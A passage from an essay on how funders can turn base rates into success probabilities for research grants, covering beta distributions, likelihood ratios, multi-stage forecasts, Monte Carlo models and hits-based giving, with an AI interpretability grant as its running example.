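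A funder could do the same by choosing classes for broad types of grant once a year, before it reads any proposals. Someone other than a grant's main supporter should then apply the classes to it. Park reports that Kahneman expects the outside view to correct deliberate exaggeration as well as honest optimism, if an independent body does the checking. Applicants may also raise their estimates if they know the funder will mark them down, which is another reason to start from the record of past projects instead of discounting the applicant's number.

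These rules prevent a grantmaker from changing the class to justify funding a favorite proposal, though someone still has to use judgment to choose the yearly classes. If the funding decision depends on which of two reasonable classes the funder uses, the write-up should give both results.

### Have AI agents made old success rates obsolete?

Almost all the rates in the table come from projects that began before AI agents could do much of the coding and analysis. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems now shorten several stages of research, from literature searches to numerical experiments. If so, two researchers in 2026 can do work that once needed a larger team, and the old rates may be too low for new projects.

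In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 British and American scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing ideas and checking results.

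If coding and analysis take up 60% of a project's time and AI makes them ten times faster, the project still takes 46% of the original time. Even if AI made them instant, the project would take 40% of the original time unless the other stages sped up too.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that checking is a constraint. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Google and OpenAI sell these tools, so they have little reason to exaggerate the tools' limits. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates.

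Experiments may be less of a bottleneck in interpretability than in biology. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less with laboratory work, but an interpretability experiment runs on a computer, and an agent can often write it, run it and analyze the results. The team still has to decide which experiments to spend its computing budget on. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow as ideas become easier to produce. The team must also check whether an apparent explanation of a model's behavior is correct.

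The effect on success rates is likely to differ by level:

| Level | Likely effect of AI agents | Use of older rates |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Higher for work done on computers, unless teams promise more | Probably too low |
| Result | Higher for finding something of value, less clear for one stated result | Adjust with care |
| Uptake | Little direct effect, and possibly lower | Still useful |
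| Large payoff | Unknown | There was never a reliable rate |

For individual results, the number of attempts matters. At the 44% rate in Scheel and colleagues' sample of registered reports, a team that can test ten independent hypotheses instead of three raises its chance of confirming at least one from 82% to 99.7%. Its chance of confirming the hypothesis the funder cares about doesn't change. More tests also produce more false positives. If all ten hypotheses are wrong and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to be confirmed.

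Uptake depends on other people's time, budgets and needs. Suppose researchers produce 50 new interpretability methods a year and AI companies adopt ten of them, an uptake rate of 20%. If AI tools double the number of methods but the companies still adopt ten, the rate falls to 10%. AI could raise uptake by making new methods easier to install and test, but this would not help when nobody needs the result, as with the DARPA diamond.

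Old data can also improve forecasts. Theising and colleagues forecast best using 30 years of history rather than the last five or ten, even though business changed enormously between 1950 and 2019. Those years predate AI agents, so the finding may not carry over to research. A funder can check by recording how much of each project's work agents do, then comparing the delivery and uptake of those projects with those of its older grants.

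## How is a base rate turned into a probability for one grant?

A funder can start from a count of past successes, allow for how well those projects match the new one, and then adjust for what it knows about this team and its plan. Suppose the two interpretability researchers who want $200,000 claim an 80% chance of delivering and a 50% chance that others will then use the work. Their figures imply a 40% chance of uptake, while starting from the record of past grants gives about 13%. Several inputs to the 13% estimate are guesses too, but the funder can see from the calculation which guesses matter most to the decision.

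### From a count to a distribution

Of the 18 DARPA programs that Richardson followed, 12 (67%) transitioned a product, but a true rate of 50% or 80% could easily have produced the same result by luck. A beta distribution expresses this uncertainty by giving a weight to every possible rate between 0% and 100%. It is written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are numbers that set its shape. Its average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as *a* + *b* grows.

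A funder who knows nothing about the rate can start with Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. Each success then adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the same rule for patients who do or don't respond to a drug. With a uniform prior, *s* successes in *n* cases give Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1).

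| Record | Distribution | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 18 DARPA programs transitioned a product | Beta(13, 7) | 65% | 43% to 84% |
| 11 of 23 early Long-Term Future Fund grants did at least as well as expected | Beta(12, 13) | 48% | 29% to 67% |
| 0 of 18 DARPA programs produced a disruptive product | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 0.1% to 18% |

The average is the probability to use for the next project from the same class. It equals (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. The uniform prior acts like two extra cases, one success and one failure, which is why the DARPA figure is 65% rather than 67%. It also keeps the forecast above 0% when no past project has succeeded.

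The interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate if the uniform prior was a reasonable starting point. It accounts only for chance variation in the outcomes of the 23 grants, so the real uncertainty is larger if those grants differ from the new project in some important way.

### Discounting a class that only partly matches

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem when a company wants to use trial results from adults as evidence about children. The adult results are often so strong that a trial in children could hardly change the answer. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) suggests that it will often be more reasonable to keep the prior centered on a similar benefit but make it wider.

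For a beta distribution, this means reducing the effective sample size, *a* + *b*, without changing the average. *Bayesian Power-Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* writes a beta distribution with average *p* and effective sample size *m* as Beta(*mp*, *m*(1 − *p*)). Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*m* + 1)).

The Long-Term Future Fund's record has an effective sample size of 25. The grants date from 2018 and 2019 and were mostly much smaller than $200,000, so a funder might count them as only ten directly relevant cases. Beta(12, 13) then becomes Beta(4.8, 5.2). The average is still 48%, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to 15 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens to between 20% and 77%. The funder has to judge how relevant the old grants are, because no formula produces the number ten.

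Discounting the prior makes the funder's estimate change faster as new results come in. If three of the funder's next four similar grants succeed, the estimate rises from 48% to 52% with the full prior, and to 56% with the discounted one.

The choice of discounting method matters when success is rare. Of Kaplan and Irvin's 25 later heart trials, two succeeded, or 8%. Suppose a funder wants each trial to count as a fifth of a case. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes multiplying both the successes and the failures by one-fifth, which leaves the average at 8%. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does the same and then adds the uniform prior, which gives Beta(1.4, 5.6) and an average of 20%. With the second method, the estimate moves closer to 50% the less the funder trusts the record. For uptake or a large payoff, 50% is a very generous starting point, so the first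 method is safer.

### Mixing several classes

When two classes both seem relevant, a funder can give each a weight and add the results:

mixed rate = weight of class 1 × its rate + weight of class 2 × its rate

The weights in an average of base rates must add up to 1. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* combined separate industry figures for neurology and psychiatry into a benchmark for neuroscience drugs. It weighted them 76% and 24%, according to the number of trials behind each, and got a success rate of 29% for Phase II.

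For uptake of the interpretability work, the funder has a rate of 26% from AIM's charities (6 of 23) and 14% from the AI safety projects in ACX Grants (1 of 7). Weighting the two rates equally gives 20%. Pooling all 30 cases gives 23%, because the charities are more numerous and so get more weight. Their number is a poor reason to weight them more if the AI safety projects are a closer match. A better approach, from the FDA's guidance, is to treat each weight as the probability that the source applies.

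If each weight is the probability that its class is the right comparison, the weights should change as results come in. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a class with a 60% success rate and one with a 20% rate, so it estimates a 40% chance of success. If its first grant succeeds, the weights move to 75% and 25%, because success is three times as likely in the first class. The estimate for the next similar grant then rises to 50%.

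### Adding evidence about the project

To update a probability with a likelihood ratio, the funder first converts it into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 48% chance is odds of 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of the grantees who succeeded had relevant experience, compared with 30% of those who failed. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds for an experienced applicant double to 1.85. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 1.85 ÷ 2.85, or 65%.

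A lack of experience is also evidence. On the same figures, 40% of the successful grantees and 70% of the unsuccessful ones had no experience. The ratio of these is 0.57, which lowers the probability to 35%. A funder that raises its estimate for experienced applicants but never lowers it for the others will be too optimistic on average.

The ratio of 2 is an assumption, since Sempere's review gave no counts for experience.

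The funder must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The 48% comes from applicants whom the Long-Term Future Fund had already chosen, probably in part because of their experience. If so, most of the grantees who failed had experience too. If 90% of successful grantees and 75% of unsuccessful ones had experience, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and the probability rises from 48% to 53%. Because the base rate describes only grantees, the funder should compare successful grantees with unsuccessful ones, not with everyone who applied.

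Pieces of evidence can also overlap. A strong publication record and a warm reference from a former supervisor may both reflect the same good project. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the funder multiplies them, the estimate rises to 79%, even though the second may add almost no information.

### Correcting an intuitive estimate

Applicants and reviewers often give one overall estimate and not a list of separate facts. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction for this case in their 1977 report:

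corrected estimate = base rate + *r* × (intuitive estimate − base rate)

Here *r* is the correlation between such estimates and the outcomes. If *r* is 0, the estimates don't help predict the outcomes, so the funder should use the base rate. If *r* is 1, the funder should use the estimate unchanged.

In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The editor believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a rough *r* of 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

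Benjamin and colleagues' survey of clinical trials allows the same calculation for researchers. The investigators' forecasts ranked a successful trial above an unsuccessful one 76% of the time, so *r* is about 0.5. Their forecasts of whether a trial would close on time ranked trials correctly 55% of the time, so *r* is 0.1. With *r* at 0.5, the interpretability researchers' claim of an 80% chance of delivery becomes 48% + 0.5 × 32%, or 64%. The likelihood ratio gave 65%, but the two results are close only because of the numbers assumed.

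The correction has two weaknesses when the estimate is a probability. First, it doesn't remove optimism that all applicants share. On average, the trial investigators estimated a 60% chance of a significant benefit, and 43% of the trials showed one. An estimate of 60% was therefore typical and gives no reason to expect better than 43%, but the formula raises the forecast to about 51%. Replacing the base rate inside the brackets with the average applicant's estimate solves this.

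The second weakness has the opposite effect, because multiplying by *r* tends to pull forecasts of a project's success too close to the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky were considering quantities such as sales, where intuitive forecasts vary about as widely as the outcomes. Forecasts of success vary less than the outcomes, since a project either succeeds or fails while most forecasts lie somewhere between 0% and 100%. A funder with enough scored forecasts of its own should use them to calculate the best multiplier.

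Those records are also a better guide to how well experts predict than the experts' own assessments. Kahneman and Tversky warn that people remember the striking cases in which a strong first impression proved right. They also say that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

An expert may object that corrected forecasts rarely predict something exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many others as exceptional.

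The funder should use only one of the two methods for any given piece of evidence. If the researchers estimated an 80% chance of success because of their experience, correcting that estimate and then applying a likelihood ratio for experience would count their experience twice.

### The interpretability grant, step by step

If the funder values uptake at $1 million and thinks nobody would use the work without its funding, a $200,000 grant breaks even at a 20% chance of uptake.

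| Step | Funder | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for delivery, from Beta(4.8, 5.2) | 48% | Not used |
| Chance of delivery, after a likelihood ratio of 2 for experience | 65% | 80% |
| Chance of uptake if the team delivers | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of uptake | 13% | 40% |
| Expected value before the cost | $130,000 | $400,000 |

The applicants' estimate is three times the funder's, which is enough for the grant to return twice its cost instead of losing money. Neither of the applicants' figures, for delivery or for uptake, looks outrageous. Most of the difference comes from uptake, where their figure is 2.5 times the funder's, compared with 1.2 times for delivery.

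The 48% is only a rough measure of delivery, because achieving a grant's purpose can be harder than doing the promised work, and because the six unclear grants count as failures. The 20% for uptake is an assumption. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Chance of delivery | Chance of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 13% |
| Leave out the six unclear grants (11 of 17) | 77% | 15% |
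| Base rate at the bottom of its interval (20%) | 33% | 7% |
| Base rate at the top of its interval (77%) | 87% | 17% |
| Experience tells the funder nothing (ratio of 1) | 48% | 10% |
| Experience is strong evidence (ratio of 4) | 79% | 16% |
| Uptake if delivered is 10% | 65% | 6.5% |
| Uptake if delivered is 40% | 65% | 26% |

Only the last change makes the grant worthwhile. Even if the team were certain to deliver, the grant would only break even, because the chance of uptake would then be 20%. The funder therefore has little reason to spend more time investigating the team's experience. It should find out whether the chance of uptake after delivery is above the break-even point of 31%, for example by asking AI companies whether they would use the method.

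If the work had a 5% chance of finding users without this funder's money, the grant would add only 8 percentage points, worth $80,000.

### Mistakes in multiplying stages

The second probability in the chain must apply only to projects that passed the first stage. A funder that multiplies an uptake rate for all funded projects by 65% counts the failures to deliver twice. AIM's 26% would cause this double counting because it includes charities that closed. The 14% from ACX Grants would not, because all seven projects had delivered something.

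Stages also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all teams are strong, with an 80% chance of delivering and an 80% chance of uptake if they deliver, while the other half have a 20% chance at each stage. The overall chance of success is 34%, the average of 64% and 4%. Multiplying the average chance of delivery, 50%, by an assumed 50% chance of uptake gives only 25%. That is too low because most teams that deliver are strong, which raises the chance of uptake after delivery to 68%. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) avoids this error by multiplying the stage probabilities for each drug before averaging across drugs.

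In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a forecast that Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made his overall chance about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, and Yudkowsky suspects that Silver's later probabilities did not allow for this. One surprising result doesn't show that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low initial figure may have been reasonable.

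Yudkowsky adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of success, the project has a 60% chance overall, but a cautious reviewer who puts each step at 80% gets 11%.

The third problem is that a project may succeed by a route that isn't on the list, as DARPA's rocket sensor did when it ended up in an artillery shell. If the interpretability researchers don't deliver what they promised, somebody may still use their code or learn from their negative result. A 5% chance of this adds 0.35 × 5%, or nearly 2 percentage points, which raises the chance of uptake from 13% to about 15%.

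Several readers objected to calling the method a fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, and one commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, said its top forecasters did it all the time. A short chain is easier to get right than a long one, and the funder can check the product against a base rate for the final outcome. Here the product, 13%, is close to the ACX rate of 14%, though with only seven projects this is weak support.

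### How published grant models use these inputs

Coefficient Giving used a similar chain for a grant to develop a standard way of finding lead in paint with a handheld scanner. Staff estimated a 50% chance (plausible range 40% to 75%) that the work would produce a published reference method. They assumed that countries with 20% (10% to 40%) of the lead burden in poorer countries would then adopt it. The estimated return was about 6,500 times the cost, and it stayed above the funder's bar of roughly 2,000 when staff moved any single input to the pessimistic end of its range.

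However, changing one input at a time can hide the risk that several turn out badly together. If adoption is 10% and the method gets 5% of the credit for the benefits, both pessimistic values, the return falls to about 1,600. Monte Carlo simulations would test such combinations automatically, but Coefficient Giving says its staff rarely use them.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which describes models built for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, estimates how much research a program produces by changing students' careers. It multiplies the chances that a student seriously pursues the field, enters a top PhD program and gets a research job, then subtracts what would have happened without the program. In its simplest example, a $200,000 program supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. That comes to an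 expected 11.6 years of research, or 58 years per $1 million.

The model's inputs are mostly first guesses, made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. Some other inputs affect the result more than the probabilities do. Including the career chances and the relative value of different jobs raised the estimate for undergraduate stipends about fivefold. Later adjustments for productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of future research divided it by about 50.

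FutureSearch forecasts uptake directly, without the stages, and also forecasts the effect of smaller donations. For ControlAI, it forecasts that the first $250,000 would raise the chance of success from 39% to 54%, and the next $750,000 would raise it to 70%. That is 6 percentage points per $100,000 for the first part and about 2 for the rest, so a funder that considers only the full request could miss the best use of its money.

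### What a Monte Carlo model adds

For a single grant, the funder needs only the average probability. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI companies are open to outside interpretability tools. The project has a 43% chance of uptake if they are and a 3% chance if they aren't. The weighted average is 13%, and the grant is worth $130,000 before costs, the same as if the funder were sure that the chance of uptake was 13%. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) calculates a drug trial's probability of success in the same way, by averaging the trial's chances over the plausible sizes of the drug's effect.

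This shortcut works only if the probability of success is independent of the payoff. If AI companies are open to outside tools, more of them may adopt the method, which makes success both more likely and more valuable. If uptake is worth $2.2 million in that case and $600,000 otherwise, the average value is still $1 million, but the grant's expected value rises from $130,000 to $250,000, which is more than the grant costs.

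A Monte Carlo model captures this only if its builder links the two inputs. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* draws most of its inputs independently. The organization warns that the correlations it left out could reverse some of the model's comparisons, and that putting a distribution on something nobody understands can create false confidence.

Uncertainty about the probability matters much more for a portfolio. Suppose the funder makes ten such grants, all of which depend on whether AI companies are open to outside tools. It should expect 1.3 successes either way, but the range of likely results changes:

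| Result of ten grants | Each has a separate 13% chance | All have 43% or all have 3% |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | 25% | 55% |
| Four or more successes | 3% | 17% |

A model that treats the ten grants as independent would assign a low probability to all ten failing, when that is the most likely result. To avoid this, the simulation should draw once per run whether the companies are open, and use that value for all ten grants.

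The same uncertainty can make a pilot grant worthwhile. At a 13% chance of success, the full $200,000 grant loses $70,000 in expectation, so the funder should reject it. But suppose the funder can first pay $25,000 for a rough prototype to find out whether AI companies are interested. There is a 25% chance that they are, in which case the full grant is worth $430,000, a gain of $230,000. The option to continue is therefore worth $57,500, more than the pilot's $25,000 cost. If the funder already knew that the chance of success was exactly 13%, it would learn nothing from the pilot and would waste that money.

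A real pilot can give the wrong answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance of uptake to 26%, which still justifies the full grant. But the funder would sometimes pay for a project that nobody wants and sometimes reject a good one, so the pilot's value falls to $20,500, less than it costs.

The drug company GSK makes similar decisions when its boards consider whether to approve the next stage of a drug's development. Teams must first present both the probability of success and the distribution behind it. According to *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017), this has led the company to release money in stages for some drugs, or to add rules for stopping the next trial early if it is unlikely to succeed.

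## Does the success rate matter when a few grants produce most of the value?

A funder can fail with most of its grants and still do more good per dollar than one that rarely fails. Between 2010 and 2012, Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within the US aid agency USAID, backed 41 new ideas for reducing poverty. Five of them, including water-treatment dispensers and affordable glasses, produced benefits worth over $17 for every dollar spent on all 41, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. The fund would have been an excellent investment even if the other 36 had achieved nothing, which would have meant a success rate of 12%.

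The success rate still matters. Large payoffs are so rare that funders mostly have to guess their probability, and how often projects achieve ordinary success is one of the few things they can check that guess against.

### The case for backing long shots

Open Philanthropy argued in its 2016 essay that a few enormous successes probably account for much of what philanthropy achieves. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded early research on the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well.

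The essay also argues that donors are well placed to take these risks, because they don't have to make a profit or justify each decision to a wide audience. If they insist on strong evidence, they will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded.

The essay acknowledges that its historical examples could mislead because they are all successes. It argues that these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields even before their famous gifts. That limits the number of comparable donors, but not the number of other projects those donors funded. A few months later, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford 2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to answer that question. Coefficient Giving now describes some of its own hits and failures but doesn't give a count of either.

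There is better evidence that payoffs are very unequal. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight datasets on inventions from companies and universities. The top 10% of inventions earned 48% to 93% of total returns, depending on the dataset. They conclude that nobody should condemn a technology program just because many of its projects fail.

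The results from DIV support the same conclusion, though Michael Kremer, who led the analysis, also co-founded the fund. His team's estimate of the benefits per dollar rose from $5 to $17 with newer data and a wider range of benefits. Duflo and Kremer (2023) attribute most of the benefits to a handful of "superstar" innovations.

### The break-even probability

Rearranging the minimal grant model gives the chance of success at which a grant just covers its cost:

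break-even probability = cost ÷ value if successful

The grant is worth making if its chance of success is higher than this. In the invented example below, the grant that is much less likely to succeed is the better one.

| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value if successful | $250,000 | $4 million |
| Break-even probability | 40% | 2.5% |
| Estimated probability | 60% | 5% |
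| Expected value after cost | +$50,000 | +$100,000 |

Grant B has a 95% chance of failing, but its chance of success is twice its break-even probability, while A's is 1.5 times its own. If the funder could get $2 of value for each dollar spent elsewhere, both break-even probabilities would double. Grant A would then fall below break-even, and B would just reach it.

A funder that makes 20 independent grants like B should expect one hit, but it has a 36% chance of getting none. With 60 grants, that chance falls to 5%. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars (2026) says donors who claim a high tolerance for risk often make fewer than ten grants a year. If 4% of grants are hits, five grants have an 82% chance of producing no hits. Lewars recommends giving through funds that make many grants, and discloses that he manages one.

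Spreading money over more grants makes it less likely that all of them fail, but it doesn't raise the expected value of each dollar, so a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to do it for its own sake. Scherer and Harhoff warn that even large portfolios remain unpredictable, because a few successes can be so much bigger than the rest.

### Why past grants say little about hits

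Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund covered 23 grants. If 2% of a funder's grants are hits, a sample of that size has a 63% chance of containing none, so a reviewer who found no hits would have learned very little about how often they occur.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, deal with the same problem in medicine, where a small trial may show no serious side effects only because it had too few patients. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for larger samples.

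| Grants with no hits | Chance of this if 2% of grants are hits | Highest plausible hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 63% | 12% |
| 60 | 30% | 5% |
| 149 | 5% | 2% |
| 299 | 0.2% | 1% |

A funder would need about 150 grants without a hit to rule out a hit rate above 2%. Few funders of speculative work have that many comparable grants with known outcomes, and AI safety may change too much before a funder reaches that number for the early grants to remain comparable.

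The uniform prior is a poor way to fill this gap. After 23 grants with no hits, Laplace's formula gives the next grant a 1 in 25 (4%) chance of being a hit. If a hit is worth 50 times the cost of a grant, the next grant's expected value by this estimate is twice its cost. Nearly all of that apparent value comes from the prior, since the funder has never seen a hit.

Counts of ordinary successes also don't show whether a few grants produced most of the value. Sempere's review rated grants against expectations, so its results would be consistent with a single grant producing 99% of the fund's impact, as one reader pointed out. That grant might have been one that Sempere rated as less successful than hoped, though the reader thought this unlikely.

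A high success rate can be just as uninformative. Coefficient Giving was an early supporter of what became the MATS program. Over 80% of the program's participants have gone on to work in AI safety and security, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review. That rate is impressive for a training program, but it doesn't measure how likely any participant is to prevent a disaster.

Scott Alexander's attempt to value ACX Grants shows how much can depend on one project. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he estimated that startups funded by the program were worth about $50 million, of which an early investor might own 5%, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to startups. Alexander assumed that the rest had done equally well, which made them worth $10 million. The total of $12.5 million is about four times the program's cost.

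Much of the startup value came from one company. If that company accounted for half of the value, leaving it out would cut the total to about $6 million. It would also cut the value of the charitable grants from $10 million to $5 million, even though nothing about the charities had changed. Alexander calls the calculation a sanity check rather than a real number.

### Small probabilities and huge payoffs

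Suppose the two interpretability researchers say their $200,000 project has a small chance of preventing an AI disaster, and the funder values preventing it at $1 billion. The grant breaks even if that chance is only 0.02%.

| Claimed chance of preventing the disaster | Expected value before the cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $1 million |
| 0.01% | $100,000 |

The grant is worth 50 times its cost in the first row and half its cost in the last. A funder that relies on a guess could justify almost any proposal by assuming a large enough payoff.

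It also takes a funder much longer to learn from experience that a small probability is wrong. If a funder gives each of its grants a 60% chance of success and the first five fail, it has good reason to think its forecasts are too high, since accurate forecasts would lead to five straight failures only 1% of the time. But if it gives each grant a 1% chance and the real figure is 0.1%, it could make nearly 300 grants without a success before it had clear evidence that its forecasts were too high.

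The base rates for earlier levels can limit the guess. If the project can prevent a disaster only when somebody uses its method, a large payoff can't be more likely than uptake. The step-by-step estimate for this grant gave a 13% chance of uptake, so the estimated chance of a large payoff can't be higher than 13%.

A claim of 1% is consistent with a cap of 13%, but the cap makes the claim easier to examine. If 13% of such methods are adopted and 1% prevent a disaster, then about one in 13 adopted methods must prevent a disaster. If AI companies had already adopted 50 similar methods, the same rate would imply that about four of them had each prevented harm worth $1 billion. A funder who finds that implausible might instead assume that one in 1,000 adopted methods prevents a disaster. The chance of a payoff would then be 0.013%, and the grant would be worth $130,000, less than it costs.

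The figure of one in 1,000 is also a guess, and there is no base rate to check it against. But the funder is guessing about one step instead of the whole chain. If it learns that uptake is less likely than it thought, the estimated chance of a payoff falls in proportion. The cap applies only to payoffs that depend on uptake. A grant might also train someone who makes an important discovery years later, and that would need a separate estimate.

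In its 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy said it was often impossible to put a number on expected value. As an approximation, it considered how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals. This helps identify important problems, but by this measure two projects with the same best case look equally good, even if one is 100 times more likely to achieve it. Open Philanthropy relied on deep knowledge of a field to tell such projects apart.

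Coefficient Giving now describes hits-based giving more cautiously. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, so it sees a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants when the numbers are very uncertain, even if a riskier one looks better in theory.

### What success rate should a risk-taking funder expect?

The success rate a portfolio needs depends on the level of success being counted and how much each success is worth. If a success is worth ten times the cost of a grant and the other grants achieve nothing, at least 10% of grants must succeed for the portfolio to break even, but if a success is worth 100 times the cost, 1% is enough. Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund work that is "more than 90% likely to fail" therefore makes sense only when a success would be worth more than ten times the cost.

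These low rates measure how often grants produce large payoffs, not how often grantees do the work they were funded to do. If many grantees never do the work, a funder can't excuse this by saying that it takes risks.

Counting grants can also exaggerate how much money a funder loses. DIV gave small grants to early pilots and larger ones to ideas that had passed a test, so it could reject many ideas without spending much on them. Nine of its 41 innovations (22%) reached more than a million people. The Center for Global Development reports that the innovations that reached many people tended to cost little per person, build on established evidence and use existing distribution networks. A funder can check all three traits before making a grant.

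Some people see a high success rate as a sign of too much caution. When Sempere published the review of the Long-Term Future Fund, one reader's first reaction was that the results were so positive that the fund must not be taking enough risk.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals that cost the same. Sixty would achieve nothing, 38 would each produce $100,000 of value, and two would each produce $10 million. A funder that chose only from the 38 safe proposals would succeed every time and produce $100,000 per grant. A funder that chose at random would succeed 40% of the time and average $238,000 per grant. The reader who raised this possibility doubted that the fund had done worse than a lottery.

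Another reader replied that a lower success rate is good news only if projects fall neatly into safe bets, long shots and duds, and the safe bets are worth much less than the average of the other two. Many organizations can have anything from a small effect to a huge one. If such an organization repeatedly has modest success, that is a reason to expect more from its next project, while repeated failure doesn't suggest that a big success is coming.

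The success rate alone doesn't show whether a funder is too cautious, because a high rate could also come from good judgment or an easy definition of success. The size of the successes and the outcomes of the riskier proposals that the funder rejected are more useful evidence.

Grants that fall between safe bets and extreme long shots can also be worth funding. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that he has come around to this view, partly because of the results of the funder's work on housing policy. He once expected the best grants to be at either end of the range, because those in the middle would carry some risk and give weak feedback without enough potential gain to compensate.

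### How rewarding success discourages risk

If applicants know that a funder wants a high success rate, they have a reason to propose projects that are sure to work. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 funding periods for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They measured risk in four ways, including whether earlier work had produced extreme results, good or bad. Depending on the measure, the riskiest tenth of grants were renewed 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth.

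Part of this penalty may be justified, since researchers can be overconfident about risky ideas. But among renewed grants, patents cited the riskier research more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that public funders may feel pressure to show politicians steady success. The study could not include applicants who never won a first grant, so the full penalty may be larger.

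Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to explain why this problem is hard to fix. The scientific community can see what researchers discover, but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took, so it can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher did very little. Rewarding visible results encourages hard work, but it also encourages safe projects that reliably produce results. Larger rewards for major discoveries would encourage more risk, but would make researchers' livelihoods less secure.

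The model treats all researchers as identical and gives each of them only one project. A funder is also better placed than the scientific community to judge a team's work, because it can ask to see code, data and experiments that didn't work. It can then renew funding for a team that did careful work on a failed idea and drop one that did little.

Research can become more cautious even if nobody chooses caution. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates communities in which successful approaches to research become more common over time. Labs that take risks succeed less often, so cautious research can become dominant unless risky successes earn much larger rewards.

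The Long-Term Future Fund's managers found that many of the grants they were most excited about also created the most legal risk for the organization that housed the fund. One manager writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that this gradually affected which grants he was willing to consider.

### Harm that a success rate hides

Success rates usually count projects that did damage and projects that achieved nothing alike as failures. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back the policy it was meant to promote. Lewars advises donors to separate failures from mistakes, such as grants that do more harm than good or go to a fraudulent founder. Even a donor who expects 65% of grants to fail should worry if 65% turn out to be mistakes.

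Harm can also come from projects that look successful. Alexander describes a lobbying group that seemed excellent from the outside, but whose funders feared it was doing net harm by taking attention away from better groups. Similarly, if AI companies adopt an interpretability method that misses dangerous behavior, it may make them less careful.

A grant model can include harm by subtracting its expected cost:

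break-even probability = (cost + chance of harm × size of harm) ÷ value if successful

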